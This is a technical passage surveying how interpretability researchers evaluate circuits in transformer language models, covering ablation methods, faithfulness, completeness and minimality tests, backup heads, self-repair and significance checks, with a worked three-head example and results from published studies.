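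The choice of replacement value does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. When selected heads were zero-ablated, mean-ablated or given values from ordinary addition, the model stopped adding one and gave the ordinary sum every time. This experiment removed only the selected heads, which disturbs the model less than removing everything except those heads. Accuracies of 0% and 100% can also hide variation that a logit difference would show.

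### Task averages in the three-head example

In the three-head example, keeping only head A scored 133% under zero ablation. If a researcher instead replaces the other heads with their averages over the task's own prompts, B contributes 0 and C contributes −1, so the output is 2*s* − 1.

| Heads kept | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 3 | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
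| All (intact model) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 100% | 93% | 0.33 |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 100% | 130% | 1.33 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 122% | 1 |

Keeping A now scores 100%, because C's average still counts against the answer. The ratios for the three prompts are 67%, 100% and 111%, which average 93%. The same run therefore has two faithfulness scores, 100% and 93%, and neither shows that A is too weak on one prompt and too strong on another.

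Replacing all three heads with their averages also scores 100%, but this isn't evidence that the heads are unnecessary. The test measures only the right answer's average lead, which is 3, and the replacement values preserve it. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the test can't detect the loss of any head whose contribution adds to the others'.

The reference distribution must therefore remove the information that the task needs. If the researcher instead takes the averages from prompts with a signal strength of 0, where A and C both write 0, then keeping no heads scores 0% and keeping A scores 133% again. In the indirect object task, the sentences with three different names remove the needed information.

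A reference distribution can also be too different from the task, as ordinary text probably was in Gao and Gao's first test. Reference prompts should lack the information under test and otherwise resemble the task's prompts as closely as possible.

If no such prompts exist, the researcher can at least compare outputs prompt by prompt. The mean absolute error is 0.33 with A kept, 1 with no heads kept and 1.33 with C kept, so A helps reproduce the variation between prompts, while keeping C alone makes the match worse than keeping no heads.

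### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so researchers can't easily tell whether a low score reflects a bad circuit or a bad test. Miller and colleagues therefore also used models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. They know the program, so they know what every connection carries.

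One of these programs calculates, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. One attention head in the second layer does the averaging. It receives the output of an earlier MLP layer and also has a direct connection from the input, which the program uses only to supply the position of each token.

Whether that connection belongs in the circuit depends on the replacement value. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling replaces the position information with an identical copy and the output does not change. By this test, the connection is unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the position information, so the program fails and the circuit has to include the connection.

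In an earlier study, three automatic search methods were judged by whether they recovered the circuit from zero ablation. The methods used resampling or approximations of it, and they did not fully recover that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did, and used the circuit that resampling requires as the correct answer. All three methods then recovered it perfectly, so the earlier result had understated how well they worked.

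They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define an optimal circuit. A researcher also has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. The program uses the direct connection whichever test the researcher chooses. The circuit found by resampling correctly describes how the model distinguishes one input from another, but it leaves out some of what the model uses.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

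Researchers and search methods often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads to the right choice. They compared circuits of the same size, so that neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model, and measured two quantities for each:

- Faithfulness, *F*, is the negative of the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts.
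- Held-out behaviour, *Q*, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including its mistakes, on 100 other prompts.

They always measured *Q* under resampling, with replacement values from three other prompts for each test prompt. In each pair, the better circuit *B* has the higher *Q* and the worse circuit *W* has the lower. Faithfulness misranks the pair if

*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*).

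They used four tasks with published circuits: indirect object identification, Python documentation, predicting the letters of acronyms, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. *Q* here is the share of completions that do so.

Some of the circuits were edited versions of the published ones, in which the researchers swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others. The rest came from four automatic search methods, each run 30 times per task. The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked:

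| Circuits compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object identification | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Found by EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
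| Found by ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

On Greater-Than with zeros, faithfulness did no better than a coin toss, which would misrank half of the pairs, leaving ties aside. The misranked choices lowered *Q* by 25.5 percentage points on average. Averages were not always more reliable than zeros, as the results for the edited indirect object circuits and the EAP-IG circuits show. Under resampling, the misranking rate for discovered circuits was 18.0% when they were scored by KL divergence, 16.4% by logit difference and 17.6% by probabilities. In ten artificial models with known circuits, the rate for discovered circuits under resampling ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

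The increase from 4.4% to 53.4% is hard to interpret, because *Q* comes from resampling. Geng and colleagues define the better circuit as the one that reproduces more of the model's answers when resampled values replace everything outside it. If zero ablation ranks the other circuit higher, the two methods give different results, and the experiment can't show which is closer to the mechanism. Measuring *Q* with zero ablation might have made resampling look like the unreliable method. The known circuits in the artificial models score between 97% and 100% on *Q*, which supports the measure. The published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34%.

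This objection doesn't apply to the misrankings under resampling, because *F* and *Q* then use the same kind of replacement, but most of these misrankings involve small losses. Among the discovered circuits for the four tasks, the median loss from choosing the worse circuit in a misranked pair was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values give 300 answers, so this loss amounts to two answers. Some of these misrankings may only reflect which prompts were in which sample. Of the 959 misranked pairs, 36 involved a loss of at least five points.

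Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to context distortion, in which replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it. The three-head example shows how this can happen. Under zero ablation, keeping B alone has an absolute gap of 0 and keeping A alone has a gap of 1, so B ranks higher. But B writes only because A is gone. If the researcher gives B its normal signal from A, while still excluding A's own contribution to the output, B writes nothing, its gap rises to 3, and A ranks higher.

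To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search experiment. In each pair, the worse circuit had a *Q* at least 0.5 points lower, but faithfulness favoured it on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections and left the other replacements in place. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, then used held-out prompts to check the selections that had corrected the ranking. At least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

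This is good evidence that the rankings depend on the signals around a circuit, but weaker evidence that restoring signals favours the better circuit in particular. Each pair had up to 50 chances to change, and the researchers ran no matched random controls. If restoring random signals also reversed many correct rankings, the 96 reversals would be less convincing. The researchers describe the method as a diagnostic rather than a new faithfulness score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself.

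### Optimal ablation

If replacement values can disrupt the kept components, a researcher can try to choose values that do as little harm as possible. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation lowers performance, deletion and spoofing, and want to measure only deletion. Deletion removes information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives it contradictory signals.

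Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant *a* that minimises

average loss(model with the component set to *a*, intact model),

where the loss measures how far the two outputs differ. The constant is the same on every prompt, so it contains no information about a particular one. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. A resampled value, for instance, is a random choice among constants, and its expected loss is an average of their losses, which can't be below the lowest of them. Any additional loss under zeros, averages or resampling must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the task average and adjusting it with gradient descent.

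Spoofing appears to be large on indirect object identification. For the median head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had 62% less KL divergence from the full model than the best one under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one under resampling.

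The published circuit also compares better with alternatives under optimal ablation. Under the other ablation methods, Li and Janson found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less divergence than the published one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. They take this as a sign that Wang and colleagues had found mostly the right components and that spoofing had worsened the circuit's scores on the older tests.

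The optimisation can also achieve a low loss by making the circuit work in a way that the intact model never uses. In the three-head example, suppose a researcher keeps only B and looks for the best constants for A and C. Setting both to zero makes B write 1.5*s*, which matches the intact model on every prompt. Optimal ablation gives B a perfect score because it selects the value of A that activates the backup head.

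Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Wang and colleagues' eight backup name movers are a reason to doubt this, since they come from the same model and task.

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) uses optimal ablation differently from Li and Janson. It learns a constant for each component separately, then uses these constants when searching for circuits. This saves computation, but a constant that works best when one component is ablated may not work best when hundreds are. MIB also minimises the loss on the correct answers, whereas Li and Janson minimise the difference from the intact model's predictions.

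*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) learns all the replacement constants for a circuit together and tests whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Optimal ablation improved agreement with the model for some of the Python documentation circuits, but large gaps remained for indirect object identification. Adding 63 combinations of heads and positions to an indirect object circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. In that case, missing components seem to have been a bigger problem than the replacement constants.

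### Matching the ablation to the claim

Some choices follow directly from the circuit's description. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit with edge ablation if it specifies connections, and at particular positions if it specifies those. The other choices depend on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Given that a name comes next, these heads choose the right one | Replace the complement with averages or resampled values from similar sentences with no repeated name |
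| These components also make the model expect a name | Zero-ablate the complement |
| These connections are enough | Ablate all other connections |
| The model needs these heads | Ablate the selected heads and keep the complement |
| These heads' outputs can carry the answer to another prompt | Restore their outputs in a run on a corrupted prompt |

When either averages or resampled values would suit the claim being tested, the choice between them depends on what the reference prompts contain. Averaging tends to cancel out the details of individual prompts, but resampled values can introduce evidence for a wrong answer. The kept components then have to outweigh that evidence, which is a harder test than producing the right answer without information from the ablated components.

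The researcher should also run the test with no components kept. If the score is close to the intact model's, the reference distribution has probably preserved the information being tested, or components outside the claim are producing the behaviour. The researcher should use the same ablation to find a circuit and to evaluate it, unless the aim is to check whether the circuit still explains the behaviour under a different one.

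Repeating the evaluation with a second kind of replacement can help explain a surprising result. If a component matters under zero ablation but not under resampling, it may supply something constant, like the positions in the compiled model, or the zeros may be disturbing later components. If it matters under resampling but not under mean ablation, the resampled values may be adding misleading information, as they did with the athletes.

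## Testing completeness and minimality

Suppose a model has two routes to the same answer and needs only one of them, like an OR gate with two inputs. Either route alone is perfectly faithful, but an account of only one leaves out half the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues use this example to motivate two further criteria. The set should be complete, containing every component that the model uses for the task, and minimal, containing no component that is irrelevant to the task.

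### Removing the same components from both

To test completeness, a researcher chooses some of the selected components, called *K*, removes them from both the selected set and the full model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness score = |*F*(selected set without *K*) − *F*(full model without *K*)|

As before, *F* is the average logit difference. The researcher ablates *K* and the whole complement in the run for the selected set, but only *K* in the run for the full model. If *K* is empty, the score is the absolute gap from the faithfulness test. A set is complete if the score is small for every *K*, although the definition sets no threshold for "small".

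In the two-route model, suppose the selected set is the first route and *K* is that whole route. Removing *K* leaves the selected set empty, so it fails, while the full model still produces the answer through the second route.

The same thing happens in the three-head example with the set of A and C, which is 100% faithful. With zero ablation, the averages are:

| Removed from both | Set of A and C | Full model | Gap |
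|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing A from the selected set leaves only C, and the score is −1. When A is removed from the full model, B takes over and the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The gap of 3 equals the intact model's whole output. Adding B to the set closes the gap, but only because the set then contains all three heads. In a real model, the enlarged set would still be a small part of the whole, so the researcher would need to repeat the test.

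The score doesn't show whether the full model or the selected set did better, so it helps to report both averages. If the full model scores higher, components outside the set can probably replace the removed ones. If the selected set scores higher, some components outside it may make the correct answer less likely.

### Three ways to search for *K*

Wang and colleagues could test only a few of the indirect object circuit's 67 million or so subsets. They chose *K* in three ways:

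- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers. If the model has spare heads for that job outside the circuit, the circuit should suffer more than the model.
- They built up *K* one head at a time with a greedy search, which takes the best-looking option at each step.

Random subsets and whole classes produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test, as the paper acknowledges.

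Random sampling was unlikely to find these cases, because a random subset contains 13 of the 26 heads on average. The four greedy sets that the paper lists contain four to seven heads, and only about 1.4% of all subsets are that small.

The paper's appendix gives the greedy procedure:

1. Start with an empty *K*.
2. Draw 10 of the circuit's remaining heads at random.
3. Add to *K* the head whose removal changes the circuit's score the most.
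4. Repeat from step 2, keeping each intermediate *K* as a candidate.
5. Do all this ten times and keep the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores.

According to the main text, the search maximises the incompleteness score at each step, but the printed algorithm maximises the change in the circuit's own score. The algorithm uses the full model only in step 5, so a search that maximised the incompleteness score in step 3 might find higher incompleteness scores.

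Wang and colleagues found the greedy sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes. One set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. All four listed sets include at least one induction head and one previous token head. This might mean the model has other ways to detect the repeated name, but it might also result from step 3, which favours heads that matter a lot to the circuit.

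The researchers ran the same tests on the simpler circuit of 13 heads, which they call naive. This circuit had a better faithfulness score, but removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it is incomplete, since the model then scored much higher than the circuit did. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. The larger circuit's advantage is therefore that it passes the easier completeness tests, which the naive one fails.

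### Minimality

Minimality concerns each component *v* in the selected set. The researcher looks for some *K*, not containing *v*, such that removing *v* as well makes a clear difference:

minimality score = |*F*(selected set without *K* and *v*) − *F*(selected set without *K*)|

This is the formula in the paper's figure of minimality scores, and it matches the numbers in the appendix. Some copies of the main text have a different expression, which leaves out the joint removal of *K* and *v*.

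The choice of *K* matters because a component may seem useless until its substitutes are gone. In the two-route model, removing part of one route has no effect while the other is working. To show that a component in the first route matters, *K* has to disable the second. In the three-head example, with all three heads selected, the scores are:

| Head | Score with *K* empty | Highest score | A *K* that gives it |
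|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | B |
| B | 0 | 3 | A |
| C | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

All three heads pass, but B passes only if *K* contains A. The smaller set of A and C also passes, with scores of 4 and 1. A set can therefore be faithful and minimal but incomplete.

Every head in the indirect object circuit had a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. For most heads, *K* was the rest of the head's class, but some needed a more careful choice. Examples from the appendix show how much the scores vary (head 0.1 is head 1 in layer 0, and so on):

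| Head | Role | Circuit without *K* | Without *K* and the head | Score as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |

Removing head 9.6 when the other two name movers were already gone raised the circuit's score, although name movers are supposed to support the right answer. The head still passes the minimality test because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, which hides whether the score rose or fell. The whole circuit scores 2.62 in the appendix, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10, so the appendix's rows are best compared with one another.

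Minimality is easier to pass than completeness, because each component needs only one *K* that shows it matters, while a set is incomplete if there is any *K* that fails the test. Searching longer can therefore only make a set look more minimal and less complete.

### Pruning a circuit for tracking objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) used minimality to shrink a circuit. Each prompt in its task lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

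The researchers traced influences back from the output and collected 90 heads in four groups. Groups D and C find the position of the box in question, group B passes that position to the end of the prompt, and group A uses it to fetch the object. The search had no natural stopping point, so they expected some heads to be redundant.

They couldn't use a whole group as *K*. Group A alone had 50 heads, and after removing the rest of the group, no single head could restore the performance. For each head *v*, they instead ranked the other heads in its group by how much accuracy *v* added when that other head was missing. They then built *K* from up to 30% of the group, starting at the top of the ranking. A head's contribution was

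(*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(circuit without *K* and *v*)) / *F*(circuit without *K* and *v*),

where *F* is accuracy on 500 prompts. They dropped every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. The formula has no absolute value, so it also removes heads that work against the answer. The threshold is low, since 1% of an accuracy of 66% is about three answers in 500. The 72 counts a head once for each position where it works, and the list contains 67 different heads.

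The pruned circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, while random circuits of the same size scored 0%. But it was not complete:

| Removed from both | Full model | Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 19% | 0% | 19 points |
| Group B | 23% | 2% | 21 points |
| Group C | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| Group D | 58% | 46% | 12 points |
| Random subsets (average) | 11% | 0% | 10 points |

Other heads in the model can apparently partly replace groups A, B and D. Prakash and colleagues suggest that backup heads may explain part of the gap. They didn't run a greedy search, which might have found larger gaps, as it did for the indirect object circuit. Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so the gap has to be small whenever removing *K* brings both the circuit and the full model close to zero accuracy.

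### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affect the output and found others that had taken over. They labelled the eight strongest heads not already in another class as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. One of the others, for instance, mostly attends to the subject's name and copies it.

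With the name movers removed, the negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and one of them began to raise it.

The appendix shows how much the backups contribute inside the circuit. Removing the three name movers lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11. Then removing six of the backups one after another lowers it to 0.81.

Removing a single component can therefore understate its role, because the measured effect is what remains after the rest of the model has adjusted. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines the adjustment as

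self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the output by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the three-head example, zero-ablating A removes a contribution of 4 but lowers the output by 1, so self-repair is 3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation, because they also found backups in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They gave the model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", replaced one attention layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured what every later layer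 contributed to the model's top answer.

"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. When layer 18 was ablated, for instance, layer 20 partly compensated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this effect after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some MLP layers also lowered the answer's logit less than before, which further limited the drop in that logit.

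McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than removing its direct contribution alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended this to single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia models. Self-repair occurred across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. No fixed correction, such as adding back 70%, would recover the heads' true contributions.

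Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If *r* is the scale σ before the ablation divided by σ after it, then for a head whose output reaches only the final vector,

change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in direct contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and *r* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, we can look at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. *r* was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

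More recently, Ahmad and colleagues have argued that much apparent repair comes from heads that oppose other heads even in the intact model, rather than from a response to damage. In their account, these heads, which they call counterweights, write less when the heads they oppose write less. The negative name movers fit this description. In the indirect object task, Ahmad and colleagues could test seven heads that followed their proportional rule, and all seven were counterweights.

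Head B in the three-head example, by contrast, is inactive in the intact model. The incompleteness score can't distinguish an inactive backup from a second route that is always active, because either one lets the full model keep working when the selected set fails. Measuring direct contributions to the intact model's output can help tell them apart, since an active route contributes there and B does not.

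Whether an explanation should include B depends on what it is meant to explain. An explanation of how the intact model reaches its answer can leave B out, but a reader would wrongly predict from it that the model fails without A, so anyone who plans to edit or remove A needs to know about B.

Backup heads can also become part of the normal mechanism. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object sentences. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

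### Finding backups without trying every subset

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead measures how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the main heads have been ablated. In the three-head example, B's effect grows from 0 to 3 when A is ablated, while C's stays the same.

The paper tested both rankings on GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads as the right answer. Each ranking's score is the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablations scored 0.60, while ranking them by growth after removing the three name movers scored 0.94.

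This approach needs about two ablations per head instead of one for every subset, but the researcher must already know the main heads. Any heads that back up the backup heads would also stay hidden until the researcher removed the backup heads too.

### Removing the whole selected set

The cheapest check is to ablate the entire selected set and see whether the model still does the task. This is the completeness test with *K* equal to the whole set. It tests whether the set is necessary, while faithfulness tests whether it is sufficient. The three-head example shows how different the answers can be:

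| Selected set | Average with only the set kept | Average with the set removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 |

A and C are sufficient to reproduce the intact output exactly, but they are not necessary, because removing them leaves the average unchanged as B takes over.

Some papers call this removal test "completeness", so two completeness scores may not measure the same thing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this meaning in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* because testing too few subsets can make the original score unreliable. In Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, completeness is instead a score for how much of an attribution graph comes from identified features rather than unexplained error terms.

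A set can pass the faithfulness and removal tests and still be incomplete. Suppose a model needs component Z and at least one of X and Y to produce an answer. X and Z produce the answer on their own, and removing them both from the full model destroys it, so the set looks sufficient and necessary. But removing only X makes the set fail, while the full model still produces the answer using Y and Z.

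The naive indirect object circuit may be a case like this. It includes the S-inhibition heads but none of the backup name movers. If the backups depend on the S-inhibition heads as the name movers do, removing the whole naive circuit would disable the backups too, and the test wouldn't reveal that the circuit lacks them. The omission does show up when only the name movers are removed.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

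Chen and colleagues try to detect such alternatives without searching through subsets. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each input has its own effect. They test one connection at a time, both by noising (replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt) and by denoising (restoring its original value in a run on the corrupted prompt).

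| Gate with two inputs | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Output restored |
| ADDER | Output reduced | Output partly restored |

Noising therefore finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds those of OR and ADDER gates. The researchers assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

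This explains why a small circuit can score well on one test and badly on the other. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. Chen and colleagues derive these results for gates that feed directly into the output, which excludes cases like the one with X, Y and Z.

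They checked their labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but little damage for OR gates. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The inputs of OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while those of AND gates usually came from heads with different roles.

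The researchers then added denoising to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning (which learns which connections to keep). These search methods normally use only noising. They compared circuits with the same number of connections, from 100 to 5,000, on the indirect object task, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. Removing the circuits found with both interventions damaged the model more than removing those found with noising alone, though the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. Circuits found with denoising alone were less faithful.

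Using both interventions also made the results more repeatable. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 connections, two searches with different random seeds disagreed on fewer connections than with noising alone, by an average of 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. Noising-only searches may keep a different input of the same OR gate each time, which would make the circuits differ even though the model is the same.

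The labels depend on how many connections each intervention selects. If noising selects many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both interventions should select the same number. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, since the new circuits are no more faithful than the old ones.

The method can also miss silent backups, heads that start working only after another head has failed. In the three-head example, ablating B has no effect on the intact model, as with one of two active inputs to an OR gate. Restoring B's output from the intact run also has no effect, because that output is zero. Both interventions therefore miss B, which makes it harder to find than an active input to an OR gate.

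### Learning a gate for every head

*Causal head gating* considers all the heads at once. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They fit the gates in three steps:

1. Adjust all the gates to make the model predict the correct text for a task as well as possible.
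2. Continue from there with a small additional push towards 1, which keeps heads on unless they do harm.
3. Return to the result of step 1 and continue with a small push towards 0, which turns heads off unless they help.

A head is facilitating if its gate stays high whether it is pushed up or down, interfering if its gate stays low either way, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push. The procedure takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and it doesn't require pairs of original and corrupted prompts.

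In the three-head example, the method should classify A as facilitating and C as interfering. It should classify B as irrelevant, because B's gate makes no difference while A is on, so a single run wouldn't identify B as the backup. The method also rewards better performance rather than agreement with the intact model, so it would turn C off even though C is part of how the model works.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds per task. The table shows the share of heads that were clearly facilitating (a score of at least 0.5). The last two columns show the range across the four models.

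| Task | Average share | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 26% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 27% | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 53% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

Different runs often found different heads that could support the task. The researchers conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A faithful set is most likely to be incomplete under these conditions.

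The figures in the "at least one run" column can only grow as the number of runs increases. If every run on the syntax task chose a random 26% of heads, about 95% of heads would appear at least once in ten runs and practically none would appear every time. The observed figures lie between these random-choice figures and perfect agreement, so the choice of heads is partly stable. Some of the variation may come from the fitting procedure, which can reach different solutions of similar quality.

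A variant of the method is used to find heads that are necessary for one version of a task but not for another. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fail when given an instruction but still succeed when given ten examples. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the test task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell from 98% to only 92%. When they reversed the aim, the separation was only partial, because accuracy with examples fell to 0% but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%.

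## Controls, new prompts and significance tests

Causal head gating can select different heads in different runs, so even if one selection scores highly, another set might score just as well. The selected set might also do worse on other prompts. Researchers can check for these problems by scoring the components on prompts that weren't used to select them, comparing them with random sets, reporting how much the score varies between prompts, and repeating the selection with new samples.

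### Checking the intervention

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ran most of these checks on one small experiment. Each prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and GPT-2 small has to supply the fourth. Huang zero-ablated the model's 144 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

An existing program for ablating attention heads did not ablate them. Each attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side in one list, then multiplies the list by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. The program's hook, a piece of code that changes values during a run, zeroed part of the list after this multiplication instead of before it, when the heads' outputs were still separate.

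Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head before the projection gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and 2, and the 2 still depends on both heads.

On the copying task, the effects measured with the misplaced hook had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001. The mistake is easy to miss because the program runs normally and still produces a ranking. Huang added automatic tests to confirm that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing the hook restores the original output.

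### Floors and ceilings

The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but none of the prompts in a second task, simple addition. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0%, so every head would look irrelevant to addition.

Accuracy near 100% can still fall, but it doesn't reflect changes in confidence. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 90% to 55%, the model still gives the right answer, so accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.49 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Huang therefore used log-probability to choose and test heads. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on addition, and could still rise or fall.

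### Held-out prompts and intervals

Choosing the components with the largest measured effects also favours those whose effects the sample happens to overstate. Suppose none of the 144 heads had any effect, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The five highest measurements would average about 0.22 nats, but the same five heads would average about zero on new prompts. Regressions on head outputs have a similar problem when researchers score them on the prompts used for fitting.

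Huang divided 200 copying prompts into two halves, used the first to choose five heads and measured their effects on the second. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about two thirds. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Huang estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample the same size as the original set of prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. The middle 95% of 2,000 such averages ran from 0.353 to 0.474 nats.

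This interval describes how much the average effect of these five heads varies with the prompts. It doesn't account for the possibility that Huang would have selected other heads if the prompts had been different, and Huang tried only one split. Both halves also came from the same template, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of copying. If the prompts come from several templates and the claim is meant to cover new templates, the researcher should resample whole templates.

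### Random and layer-matched heads

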